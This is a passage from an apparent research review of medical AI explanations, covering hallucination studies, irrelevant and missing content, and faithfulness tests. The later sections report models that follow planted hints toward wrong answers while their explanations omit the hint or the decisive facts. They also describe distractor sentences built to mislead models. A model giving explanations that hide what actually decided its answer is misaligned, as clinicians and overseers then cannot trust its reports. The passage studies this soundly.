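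| Knowledge hallucination | 0.822 | 0.785 |
| Reasoning hallucination | 0.820 | 0.805 |

The judge agreed with the annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other. This is good evidence that the labels aren't arbitrary, and it makes the high rates of visual errors hard to dismiss. But it isn't evidence about the replacements, because a judge can label every explanation correctly even when the reference text reveals the answer.

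The judge's instructions are to flag irrelevant content as well as false content, so a true fact with no bearing on the case can be labeled a knowledge hallucination.

### Training on the reference explanations

If the references are good, a model should improve by learning from them. Yang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-9B. They generated explanations for the training questions of VQA-RAD and PathVQA in the same way as before, and filtering left 1,221 and 10,187 examples. They then trained versions of the model on the answers alone or on various parts of the explanations.

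| Question set | Trained on | Correct answers | Visual | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | No extra training | 80.4% | 32.3% | 6.2% | 3.3% |
| | Answers only | 82.8% | 28.2% | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| | Vision | 82.2% | 22.8% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| | Knowledge | 81.9% | 31.5% | 11.0% | 3.6% |
| | Vision and knowledge | 82.5% | 27.0% | 5.9% | 3.0% |
| | All three parts | 83.7% | 22.6% | 4.2% | 2.7% |
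| PathVQA | No extra training | 72.7% | 34.7% | 14.2% | 2.2% |
| | Answers only | 73.6% | 32.8% | 11.6% | 2.3% |
| | Vision | 77.1% | 30.2% | 13.9% | 2.1% |
| | Knowledge | 75.6% | 44.8% | 15.3% | 2.5% |
| | Vision and knowledge | 77.9% | 28.0% | 9.8% | 2.3% |
| | All three parts | 78.8% | 27.6% | 7.8% | 2.0% |

Training on all three parts gave the best figure in every column. Training on knowledge alone nearly doubled the rate of knowledge hallucinations on VQA-RAD, which it should have reduced, and raised the rate of visual hallucinations on PathVQA by 10 points. Accuracy still went up in both cases, so the accuracy scores alone would not have shown that the explanations got worse. Yang and colleagues describe knowledge-only training as "less stable" without visual information, but they don't test why. Perhaps a model trained to state medical facts without first describing the image learns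 to produce textbook facts whether or not they fit the case.

The gains from full training are more convincing on PathVQA than on VQA-RAD. On PathVQA, full training is 5.2 points more accurate than training on answers alone. On VQA-RAD, the difference is 0.9 points. Scores there move in steps of about 0.3 points, which implies a test set of roughly 340 questions, so the difference amounts to three questions.

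Some of the drop in hallucination rates may reflect resemblance to the references that guide the judge rather than better accuracy. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote both those references and the training explanations, so a model trained on its output will learn to mention the same things in the same style. A radiologist's blind comparison of explanations from before and after training would separate the two effects.

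### The physicians' audit

Kim and colleagues identify inference as the main problem. In the November 2025 revision of their study, they tested 11 models on seven tasks. The remaining hallucinations were audited by physicians, who attributed 64–72% of them to failures of causal or temporal reasoning rather than missing knowledge. The enalapril answers contain both a causal failure, which links a symptom to the wrong cause, and a temporal failure, which gets the order or timing of events wrong.

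The study has several parts, and they measure different things. Its seven tasks come from an existing text-only benchmark called Med-HALT. Three test reasoning: whether a model can reject a wrong answer that someone proposes as correct, notice that none of the options is right, and recognise a nonsensical question. The other four test memory of the medical literature, for example by giving the identification number of an article and asking for its title. In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the score was:

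score = (correct answers − 0.25 × wrong answers) ÷ all questions

A model that gets 80% of answers right scores 0.75. Wrong answers count as hallucinations, and the score can be calculated without checking the explanation for false sentences.

In the first version, seven annotators with medical degrees or equivalent expertise also examined explanations directly. They read the output of five models on 20 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models had to put the events of each case in order, interpret the laboratory results and suggest diagnoses.

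| Model | Ordering events | Laboratory results | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.6% | 18.7% | 22.0% |
| o1 | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0% |

These hallucination rates do not fit well with the later emphasis on reasoning. Diagnosis requires the most inference of the three tasks, yet o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors on it. GPT-4o, however, did worse on diagnosis than on laboratory results. Kim and colleagues concluded in the first version that models were relatively strong at diagnostic inference and weaker at extracting facts and dates from the text. If a model copies a date wrongly and therefore puts two events in the wrong order, the error looks like a failure of temporal reasoning even though the inference was sound.

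The annotators often disagreed about the kind of error. The agreement index compares the labels two annotators share with all the labels they used, so 1 means identical labels. It averaged 0.272 for the type of hallucination and 0.347 for the level of risk, which Kim and colleagues call moderate. In one example, three physicians read the same timeline by GPT-4o. One objected that it left out a stomach operation, which is a serious fault but not a false statement. Another objected that it ignored the timing of two doctor's visits, and the third that it put findings from the clinic and the emergency department at the wrong times.

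The labels in that version mostly recorded what an error was about, such as a condition, a medicine, a procedure or a time. They did not separate faulty reasoning from missing knowledge. If the later figure of 64–72% rests on similar labels, someone had to interpret them to identify a cause. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review, also advises caution because the finding comes from one study and one dataset.

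Users of these systems often blame hallucinations on the training data. Kim and colleagues surveyed 75 people, of whom 23 were physicians and most of the others were researchers or data analysts. When asked about causes, 31 named insufficient training data, 31 named biased training data, and 30 named model design. Few of them would have been able to tell whether an error came from missing knowledge or from a bad inference.

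### Do medical models know better?

Models trained on medical text hallucinated more than general models in a study by Kim and colleagues, which suggests that missing knowledge is not the main problem. The median share of answers free of hallucination was 76.6% for general models and 51.3% for medical ones. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that broad reasoning ability matters more than specialised knowledge. *MedVH* reports a similar pattern for models that read images, even though the medical models did better on standard medical tasks.

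However, the comparison isn't a clean test of knowledge. In the first version of Kim and colleagues' study, the medical models included MedAlpaca-13B and PMC-LLaMA, both adapted from early versions of the open model LLaMA. The general models included o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, which are much newer and stronger. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* also found that most medical models failed to beat several general ones, but it warns against concluding that medical training doesn't work, because the models also differ in generation and scale. It adds that specialised training can make a model lose some of its general abilities.

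In ClinHallu, the medical model Lingshu-7B had lower hallucination rates at all three stages than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model of the same size, and its accuracy was 10 points higher. Qwen3.5-9B, a newer and slightly larger general model, did better than both. Medical training can evidently help, but about a year of progress in general models can outweigh it. The gap between 76.6% and 51.3% is therefore weak evidence about whether hallucinations come from poor knowledge or poor reasoning.

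### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the conflict comes from differences in the tasks. ClinHallu consists of questions about images, many of them short, so a model always has something to misread and often has little to infer. The physicians' audit used long case histories and asked for a timeline in one task out of three. Any study that asks for timelines will find many timing errors, and a model listing events from a written history has no image to misread.

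The disagreement remains even without visual hallucinations. Reasoning errors make up about 37% of the remaining knowledge and reasoning hallucinations in ClinHallu for Gemini-3-Flash, 20% for Qwen3.5-9B and 28% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, well below the 64–72%. Differences in model strength alone probably don't explain the gap, because the reasoning share doesn't rise steadily with accuracy and stays below half for all 11 models.

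Different definitions probably account for much of the rest. ClinHallu counts a reasoning error only when the model has received correct premises, which may come close to stating the answer, and this keeps the rate low. The audit doesn't separate errors this way, so a physician who finds two events in the wrong order can easily mistake a misread date for a reasoning error, which raises the share attributed to reasoning. The true contribution of inference errors likely lies between the two estimates, and is likely higher for long cases than for questions about a single image.

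ClinHallu's evidence is strongest for visual errors, because their rates were measured on unaided explanations and human annotators largely confirmed the judge's labels. Its evidence that knowledge is the bottleneck on MedXpertQA is weaker, because it depends on the reference text not revealing the answer. *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks* (2026), which used text questions, shows that supplying knowledge doesn't guarantee a true answer. LLaMA-70B-Instruct hallucinated in 19.7% of its answers even when given the relevant textbook passages, yet 98.8% of its responses received the top rating for plausibility.

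Because the model was given the passages, a lack of information alone can't explain those errors. The model must have misread the passages, ignored them or reasoned badly from them, and we can't tell which from a count of false answers. The audit of case histories has the same problem. To learn how many temporal errors are errors of inference, physicians would need to record whether the model stated the dates correctly before ordering the events, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the cough.

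## Irrelevant content and missing content

A rationale can consist entirely of true statements and still be a poor argument. Some of the statements may be irrelevant to the answer, or the rationale may leave out a finding that counts against the answer.

### A test for relevance

A statement is relevant if removing it, or replacing it with its opposite, would change how well the rationale supports this answer for this patient.

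Suppose a woman has a swollen, painful calf, and her doctor asks a model whether to start a standard dose of a blood thinner. The model answers "yes" and gives three reasons:

- "Ultrasound shows a clot in the deep vein behind the knee."
- "Deep vein clots become more common with age."
- "An insect bite is unlikely, because the skin has no puncture mark."

All three statements are true. But her record also shows that she had a bleeding stomach ulcer last week, and the rationale doesn't mention it.

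| Statement | Change | Effect on the case for a blood thinner |
|---|---|---|
| Clot on ultrasound | Remove or reverse it | The main reason for treatment disappears. |
| Clots more common with age | Remove or reverse it | None, because the ultrasound has already shown a clot. |
| No insect bite | Remove or reverse it | None, because a bite would not make the clot less dangerous. |
| Bleeding ulcer | Add it | The case becomes much weaker, because the drug could restart the bleeding. |

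Reversing statements helps identify relevant ones that are easy to overlook. If the rationale had truthfully said "she has had no recent bleeding", deleting that sentence would hardly have changed how the argument reads, but reversing it would have undermined the answer.

The result also depends on what else is known. Before the ultrasound, the absence of a puncture mark would have been useful, since an insect bite can also make a leg swell.

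### True statements about the wrong patient

A fact-checker would pass all three of the model's reasons. A textbook can confirm that clots become more common with age, but not whether that matters for a patient with a visible clot.

The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that reviews medical answers for risks, gives a subtler example. An answer recommended a statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug) and cited US guidance on preventive use. The patient's LDL cholesterol was 195 mg/dL, but the guidance excludes people above 190. The guidance is real and the statin may still be the right treatment, but the citation doesn't support prescribing it to this patient.

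Models can do very well on tests of general medical knowledge and still struggle to apply it. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested ten models on Chinese-language material written by physicians. The models scored 0.975–0.997 on guideline knowledge but only 0.182–0.447 on scenarios from real laboratory practice. On those scenarios, they averaged 0.770 for identifying the clinical information and 0.165 for matching evidence to it. The scenario scores reflect failures to use knowledge and don't measure how much irrelevant text the models wrote.

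### What irrelevant text does to a model

Irrelevant text can also change a model's answer. In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) added statements that mentioned unrelated health conditions or used medical words in a non-medical sense. Accuracy fell by up to 17.9%. Retrieving outside information and training on medical text did not solve the problem, and sometimes made it worse.

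In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) made a harsher test from MedQA questions. They had a model write distracting sentences meant to suggest particular wrong answers, then kept the most misleading one for each question. One added sentence mentioned an aunt's parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers. With that sentence included, Llama-3.1-8B switched from the correct answer, "smudge cells", to "teardrop cells". In its written reasoning, the model labeled the parrot a red herring but then used it as a clue.

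Nine open models lost 19 to 32 percentage points on these questions. That is close to a worst case, because the same models lost only about 7 to 13 points on the distractors from the earlier study.

The sentence about the parrot changed the model's answer but gave no reason for the new one. This is why the relevance test is based on whether a sentence supports the answer, not on how much it influences the model. Influence alone can't identify irrelevant sentences, because the most influential sentence in an ordinary question is often a key finding.

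Asking models to filter out irrelevant information themselves had mixed results. Telling three models to ignore it changed their accuracy on the distractor questions by half a point or less. Having them identify irrelevant details before reasoning step by step lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 5.5 points on those questions and by 0.7 to 8.0 points on questions with no distractor. Having them first rewrite the case without the irrelevant material raised accuracy on the distractor questions by 2.8, 8.1 and 15.0 points.

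Hong and colleagues' own method finds the sentence that most influences the answer. It blocks the model's access to that sentence only if the model's internal representation of it fits poorly with the rest of the case. This raised accuracy by 16.7 to 22.8 points on the distractor questions and lowered it by 1.5 to 2.1 points on the original questions. The originals had no planted distractor, so the loss probably came from blocking sentences that mattered.

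Both studies put the irrelevant text in the question. Irrelevant text in a rationale could have a similar effect, since a model generates each word based on the words before it, but these experiments didn't test that. They also tested only models, so they can't show how irrelevant text in an explanation affects a clinician.

### Length, efficiency and completeness

A length limit removes text regardless of what it contributes. If the model in the calf example had started with the sentence about age, a one-sentence limit would have kept that sentence and cut the ultrasound result. A limit also leaves less room to mention the bleeding ulcer.

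A better measure would separate useful steps from padding and also check for gaps. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, attempted this with MedR-Bench, a set of 1,453 cases from published case reports. GPT-4o divides a model's reasoning into steps and labels each one as a citation of the input, a repetition, a redundancy or actual reasoning. Only steps labelled as reasoning count as effective. The scores are:

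efficiency = effective steps ÷ all steps

factuality = factually correct effective steps ÷ effective steps

completeness = reference steps found in the model's reasoning ÷ all reference steps

If a rationale has ten steps, of which eight are effective and six of those are correct, its efficiency is 80% and its factuality is 75%. The reference steps come from the case report's discussion, and if the rationale covers six of nine, its completeness is 67%.

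The test covered five models from late 2024 and early 2025. Most had efficiency above 90%, but completeness was typically between 70% and 80%, so missing steps were a bigger problem than padding. When models were given all the test results and asked for a diagnosis, DeepSeek-R1 was the most efficient, at 97.2%. Qwen-QwQ was much less efficient, at 71.2%, but had the highest completeness of the open models, at 80.0%. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to its verbose reasoning, which covered more of the reference steps.

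However, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking reached 83.3% completeness without Qwen-QwQ's low efficiency, so verbosity isn't the only way to achieve completeness. This comparison is between different models, so it doesn't show what would happen if one model had to write less.

Efficiency differs slightly from relevance. In the calf example, "ultrasound shows a clot" is the decisive finding, but GPT-4o could label it a citation and count it as ineffective because it only restates the input. Factuality is also incomplete, because it doesn't count false statements in steps that GPT-4o has labelled ineffective.

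Completeness is the least reliable of the three measures. Human evaluators checked samples of 100 cases and found GPT-4o's judgements 98% accurate for effectiveness, 99% for factuality and 90% for completeness. A case report may also omit some of its authors' reasoning, and a model can't lose points for missing those steps. *M3CoTBench* (2026) measures the efficiency of reasoning about medical images, along with its correctness, impact and consistency.

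### OpenMedReason's filter

Developers can also remove irrelevant rationales before training on them. Baghbanzadeh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *OPENMEDREASON*, built a collection of about 450,000 medical image questions with explanations. For the 196,000 core examples, which come from figures in biomedical papers, one model drafts an explanation from the image, its caption, the surrounding text and the correct answer. GPT-5-mini then removes unsupported claims and digressions. Finally, GPT-5 rejects the example if it fails any of three criteria:

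- Source consistency: the image and source text support every claim.
- Answer justification: the explanation shows how the evidence leads to the answer.
- Reasoning utility: the content helps reach this particular answer.

The utility criterion tests for relevance. It rejects explanations that are mostly generic medical background, irrelevant details from the source, or overlong discussion of why other answers are wrong.

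Baghbanzadeh and colleagues don't report how many explanations GPT-5 rejected or on which grounds, although GPT-5 had to list the failed criteria each time. Readers therefore can't tell how common irrelevant explanations were, or whether many explanations failed only the utility criterion.

One of their published examples shows how hard it is to separate relevant content from irrelevant content. A CT scan taken after tumour surgery shows a gap in the inferior vena cava, the large vein that returns blood from the lower body, and the question asks which complication is most likely. The explanation also rules out an abscess, which is relevant because an abscess is one of the answer options. But it rules out a pseudoaneurysm (a leak from an artery) twice, and the second mention adds nothing.

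None of the three criteria covers missing contrary findings. If someone deleted the sentences about age and insect bites from the calf example, the remaining sentence could pass all three because it is true, supports the answer and contains no padding, even though it leaves out the ulcer.

A physician reviewed 100 examples from the accompanying benchmark and judged the explanation true to its source in every case. This review checked grounding, so it doesn't show whether the explanations were relevant or complete. A rubric on which doctors score sufficiency and clinical value would come closer to measuring that.

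### Omission as a separate fault

An omission is hard to spot because the reviewer has to know what the explanation should have included. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* lists "critical clinical omission" as one of its eight categories of hallucination and defines it as leaving out clinically important information needed for a reliable assessment or recommendation. This is broader than the usual meaning of hallucination, since the remaining text may be entirely true, but it gives reviewers a reason to look for gaps.

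The other seven categories cover misunderstood tasks, misread text, misread images, false medical knowledge, bad inferences, fabricated evidence and unsupported claims. None of them covers material that is true but irrelevant. Training a model to pass a check based on these categories would therefore reward it for adding important warnings without penalising it for adding needless ones.

Results on the OpenMedReason benchmark show a similar imbalance. GPT-5-mini turns each reference explanation into a checklist of visual findings, medical facts and inferences. A "presence" score measures the share of these items that a model's explanation mentions, and a "correctness" score measures the share of mentioned items that it gets right. On visual findings, Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.8% for presence and 91.2% for correctness, so it was more likely to leave out an expected finding than to misdescribe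 one it mentioned.

Baghbanzadeh and colleagues report that training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on their collection raised its presence score for visual findings from 45.1% to 74.3%, and for medical facts from 47.2% to 89.2%. Some of this gain may come from learning to write like the references, since the same procedure produced both the references and the training data. The scores don't penalise material outside the checklist, so a model could improve its presence score by writing more.

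In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared how well models detect added and missing material. They started with correct chains of medical reasoning and had models introduce errors, such as inserting a redundant step or deleting a safety check. Physicians reviewed the results. The score in the next table is the average of two F1 scores, one for identifying faulty steps and one for identifying correct steps.

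| Error in the chain | Nine leading models, average | Small model trained on this task |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant step inserted | 64.5% | 87.5% |
| Distractor inserted | 67.0% | 87.5% |
| Prerequisite step deleted | 71.4% | 84.1% |
| Safety check removed | 72.9% | 85.1% |

The leading models did worse on chains with added material, while the trained model did slightly worse on chains with missing material. Many chains contained several kinds of error, so these scores only partly separate the effects of each kind. Counting only the steps that physicians had linked to each error shows the trained model's weakness on missing material more clearly. It caught 95.5% of the distractors but only 68.8% of the missing safety checks and 53.4% of the missing prerequisites. If developers used it to choose between rationales, it would remove most of the distractors but let many incomplete arguments through.

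Adding training examples with missing safety checks raised the detection of that error by 20.2 points, but also raised the share of correct chains with at least one false alarm by 1.6 points. For missing prerequisites, the increases were 7.4 and 1.3 points. If a model had to revise its rationale after every alarm, some false alarms could lead it to add unnecessary steps. The errors in this benchmark were deliberate insertions and deletions, so the results show how detectable each fault is, but not how often models commit it unprompted.

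## Correct answers with wrong or unfaithful reasons

The explanation for a correct answer can be wrong, for example because it describes a finding that isn't in the image. It can also be unfaithful, meaning that something other than the stated reasons determined the answer. People often confuse these faults because neither lowers an accuracy score, but an explanation can have one without the other.

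Suppose an X-ray shows a break in the left seventh rib, and the question is whether any rib is broken. The answer and the reasoning can each be right or wrong.

| | Reasoning right | Reasoning wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | Describes the break in the left seventh rib and answers "yes" | Describes a break in the right fourth rib, which is intact, and answers "yes" |
| **Answer wrong** | Describes the break in the left seventh rib but answers "no" | Describes every rib as intact and answers "no" |

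The table leaves out faithfulness, which can vary within each cell. A model might give a right but unfaithful explanation if it answers "yes" because the question mentions a fall, then describes the correct rib. Another model might mistake a shadow on the right fourth rib for a break, answer "yes", and report that as its reason, which would make its explanation wrong but faithful.

### GPT-4V on image quizzes

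Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of right answers with wrong reasons in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*. They tested GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, on 207 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. The model had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and reason to an answer, under separate headings. Nine physicians answered the questions in their own specialties, then graded each part of the model's response against the journal's official explanation.

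GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly and the physicians 77.8%, a difference that isn't statistically significant. With reference materials, the physicians reached 95.2%. But more than a third of GPT-4V's correct answers came with a flawed explanation. (An earlier preprint gives 27.3%.)

| Flawed part | Share of correct answers | Approximate number (of 169) |
|---|---|---|
| Image description | 27.2% | 46 |
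| Medical knowledge | 8.9% | 15 |
| Reasoning | 12.4% | 21 |
| At least one part | 35.5% | 60 |

A developer who selected training explanations only by whether the answer was correct would keep all 60.

Some of these flaws matter more than others. In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis from several pieces of evidence. It failed to recognise that two skin lesions seen from different angles had the same cause, but this hardly weakens the diagnosis. Another case involved pupils that respond to near objects but not to light. GPT-4V chose the right answer but gave no sound reason for ruling out Argyll Robertson pupil, which has the same sign but a very different cause, so its choice between the two was unsupported.

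The 35.5% also depends on the grader, because only one physician graded each question. When Jin and colleagues had more physicians grade 34 of the cases, agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.70 for reasoning but only 0.47 for image descriptions, where most of the flaws were. Physicians who answered more questions correctly also tended to find more flaws. If that reflects skill, the weaker graders missed some flaws and the true share is higher, but a comparison of nine specialties can't establish this.

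*Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*, a study of a Japanese radiology board exam, reports that newer models beat GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. The best of them, OpenAI's o3, scored 72% with the images and 67% without, so it could reach most of its correct answers from the text alone. Correct reasons are harder to produce without images. When Baghbanzadeh and colleagues used blank images, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by 24% and its reasoning score by 42%.

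### Contradictions in mammography

*Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (Nam, Fensore and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers and explanations of four small open models. One task was to assign a mammogram to a BI-RADS category, a standard code from 0 to 6 for a radiologist's conclusion. Category 0 means the patient needs more imaging, and category 1 means the mammogram is normal.

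Each model gave an answer and a one-sentence explanation. Software then identified the category the explanation named or described, and sorted the responses into four groups. The table covers 5,106 mammograms and excludes explanations the software couldn't interpret. Nam and colleagues report the last column, and the other columns are estimates based on their accuracy figures.

| Model | Both right | Only answer right | Only reasoning right | Both wrong |
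|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 34% | 8% | 2% | 56% |
| Lingshu-7B | 12% | under 1% | under 5% | 83% |
| InternVL3-8B | 8% | under 1% | 4% | 89% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 3% | 1% | 4% | 92% |

The models usually gave a wrong answer with an explanation that matched it. None did better than always choosing the most common category, which would score 59.4%. About a fifth of MedGemma's correct answers came with an explanation that pointed to a different category. However, the software that categorized the explanations agreed with a human annotator on only 81% of 120 explanations, so some of these mismatches are probably software errors.

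"Reasoning right" is also a weak standard because it requires only that the explanation point to the right category. For one mammogram whose correct category was 0, InternVL3 answered "0" and was marked correct, but its explanation described a normal breast, which is category 1. The software still counted the answer and explanation as agreeing, so the four buckets miss this kind of contradiction.

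MedGemma also described that mammogram as normal, answered "1" and was marked wrong. Its answer followed from its description, but the description was probably wrong, because the reference answer called for more imaging. A doctor who looked at the film could use MedGemma's explanation to find its mistake, whereas InternVL3's explanation would give the same doctor a reason to reject a correct answer.

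Nam and colleagues say they can't tell whether the explanations reflect how the models decided. But shuffling the answer options and adding fillers such as "Not Applicable" changed 40–99% of the answers. The breast tissue hadn't changed, so an explanation that cites only the tissue can't fully explain those answers.

### What a faithfulness test looks for

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, divide faithfulness into four conditions:

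- Relevance: changing a stated step would change the answer.
- Dependence: the answer rests on the stated reasoning, not on something else.
- Completeness: the explanation includes every decisive factor.
- Soundness: the steps meet the standards of correct reasoning.

Soundness fits poorly with the other conditions because, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge, an accurate report of bad reasoning is still faithful. The first three conditions concern the link between explanation and answer, which researchers test by changing something and seeing whether both change.

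| Change | Sign of an unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|
| Insert a hint | The answer follows the hint, but the explanation doesn't mention it. |
| Alter the image or the case | The answer depends on details that the explanation leaves out, or not on those it cites. |
| Edit a reasoning step | The answer stays the same although the edited reasoning implies another. |

### Inserting a hint

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, added hints such as "The correct answer is option B" to 100 MedQA questions. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in 51% of these explanations, while the other two almost never did.

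Moll and colleagues (2025) had tried a similar test with chest X-rays in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*. According to *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal and Mahanta, 2026), they added a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer or a bounding box, and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Text cues changed the explanations more than image cues did, and a model's accuracy was a poor indicator of the quality of its explanations.

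In a larger study, *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) took 8,627 questions and added either a bare assertion that a wrong option was correct or an invented clinical claim supporting it. The bare assertion was more effective. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 49% of the time after an assertion and 21% after an invented claim.

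On 1,153 of the questions, they also checked whether each response mentioned the hint. The next table gives the results for bare assertions. Its last column is the product of the other two.

| Model | Responses that don't mention the hint | Of these, share giving the hinted answer | Share of all responses that do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 73% | 88% | 64% |
| OSS-120B | 93% | 72% | 67% |
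| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 61% | 53% |

More than half of each model's responses therefore gave the planted wrong answer without mentioning the hint it came from. The longer reasoning that models write before responding omitted the hint in only 2–19% of cases. But OpenAI withholds GPT-5.4's full reasoning, so a clinician using that model would see only the response.

Reasoning that omits a hint can still carry its influence. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 chains of thought in which R1-14B had adopted a hint without mentioning it. They cut each chain off at various points, attached the first part to the same question without the hint, and had the model finish. The more of the chain they kept, the more likely the model was to give the answer the hint had suggested. In the terms used by Barez and colleagues, the answer depended on the reasoning, but the reasoning was incomplete.

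*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to treating every unmentioned hint as proof of unfaithfulness, because an explanation is a summary and leaves things out. The objection is reasonable for minor influences, but a reader needs to know about a hint that decided the answer. Hint tests are also limited because they show only how a model handles a planted cue, not what determined its answer to an ordinary question.

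### Altering the image or the case

Researchers can also remove facts that were already in the question. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, compared two quantities for each fact in a case:

effect = difference between the model's answers with and without the fact

mention rate = explanations that present the fact as a reason ÷ all explanations

The difference is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if removing the fact does not change the probability of any answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation between effect and mention rate, so it is high if the explanations most often cite the facts that most affect the answer.

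On 30 MedQA questions, the scores were 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These estimates are rough, and Claude's plausible range is 0.01 to 0.59. One question asks for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat and refuses food.

| Fact in the case | Effect on Claude's answers | Claude's mention rate |
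|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

The patient's mental status had the largest effect of any fact in the case, and Claude's explanations never mentioned it. A doctor reading them would conclude that her vital signs mattered most.

Removing one fact at a time can make an explanation look less faithful than it is. Afolabi and colleagues had models quote the words in the question that supported each reasoning step, then blanked out those words. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. But exam questions often contain overlapping clues. One question describes a baby with recurrent infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, and a model that relied on all three clues might still reach the diagnosis if the mention of silver hair were removed.

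They also report that removing words corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong, and they take this as further evidence that the cited steps were unnecessary. However, ChatGPT-5's correction rate is based on only eight wrong answers, and all three models became slightly less accurate overall.

Felizzi and colleagues found that when a question was paired with different images, models sometimes gave the same answer but supported it with contradictory descriptions. It is hard to see how either description could have determined the answer.

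### Editing a reasoning step

Bhowal and Mahanta tested more directly whether models' answers depend on their stated reasoning. They ran LLaVA-Med and MedGemma on 1,000 VQA-RAD questions each, and had GPT-4o-mini change one clinical detail in each explanation so that it implied a different answer. For instance, if a model had written that the heart looks enlarged, the edited version might describe a heart of normal size. If the answer depends on the explanation, a "yes" to "Is the heart enlarged?" should then become "no".

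The models received the edited text either as outside evidence or in the place where their own reasoning would normally be, so that they only had to add the answer. The main score is:

mediation score = answers that match the edited reasoning ÷ questions where the edit implies a new answer

| How the model received the edited text | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| As outside evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
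| In place of its own reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |

These scores are for questions with a fixed set of answers, mostly yes or no. Rewording the reasoning without changing any facts altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the edited details clearly mattered. The text's position also mattered, especially for LLaVA-Med, which adopted the implied answer only 16.0% of the time when the researchers merely labelled the text "your own earlier finding".

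The results differ widely by kind of detail, which the averages don't show. When the text replaced their own reasoning, LLaVA-Med followed 86.0% of edits to whether a finding was present, and MedGemma followed 74.3%. They followed 17.2% and 47.4% of edits that swapped left and right, although each of these two figures is based on fewer than 40 questions.

Bhowal and Mahanta's test doesn't establish their conclusion that such a model's reasoning is what produced its answer. An edit from "fracture" to "no fracture" nearly states the new answer, so the model may only be copying it. The test also measures how a model responds to altered reasoning, so it doesn't show whether the original reasoning came from the image or from a cue in the question.

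A high score isn't always desirable either, because a careful reader would notice that the edited text contradicts the unchanged image. MedGemma often followed the text instead, and its accuracy fell from 71.8% to 47.6% when it received the edited text as evidence.

### Whether faithfulness matters to a clinician

Many developers assume that a chain of thought reveals how a model decided. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify papers from 2024 and 2025, and found that 14 of 35 on medical AI relied on this assumption for a central claim. They warn that it leads to misplaced trust. A strong version of the argument, applied to a clinician, has three premises:

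1. A clinician reads an explanation to decide whether to rely on the answer.
2. An explanation gives a reason to rely on the answer only if it reports what determined the answer.
3. An unfaithful explanation does not report what determined the answer.

It follows that an unfaithful explanation is useless to the clinician. The third premise is true by definition, and the first describes the usual purpose of these explanations, so the argument depends on the second. The case for it is that a doctor who relies on a colleague's opinion trusts how the colleague reached it. Even excellent reasons are no evidence of good judgement if the colleague made them up afterwards.

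Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) reject that premise for single decisions. In their example, a program reports that a maze has a way out and draws the path. Anyone can trace the path to confirm the answer, however the program found it. Similarly, if a model reports a collapsed lung and describes where its edge is visible, a radiologist can look there. A visible edge supports the diagnosis even if the model's "yes" came from the wording of the question.

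They also reviewed 29 comparisons from earlier studies of people making decisions with AI advice. In the five where the explanation let people verify the answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, explanations gave no clear benefit of this kind. The authors decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and only one of the tasks, choosing treatment for sepsis, was clearly clinical.

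The reply refutes the claim that unfaithful explanations are always useless. Even Barez and colleagues allow that some unfaithful reasoning is useful if someone validates it. But few medical explanations let a reader verify the answer as easily as a drawn path verifies the solution to a maze. A radiologist can quickly check a claim that a marked spot is a nodule. Checking a claim that there are no nodules means reading the whole scan, which is the work the model was supposed to save. A patient may be unable to check either claim.

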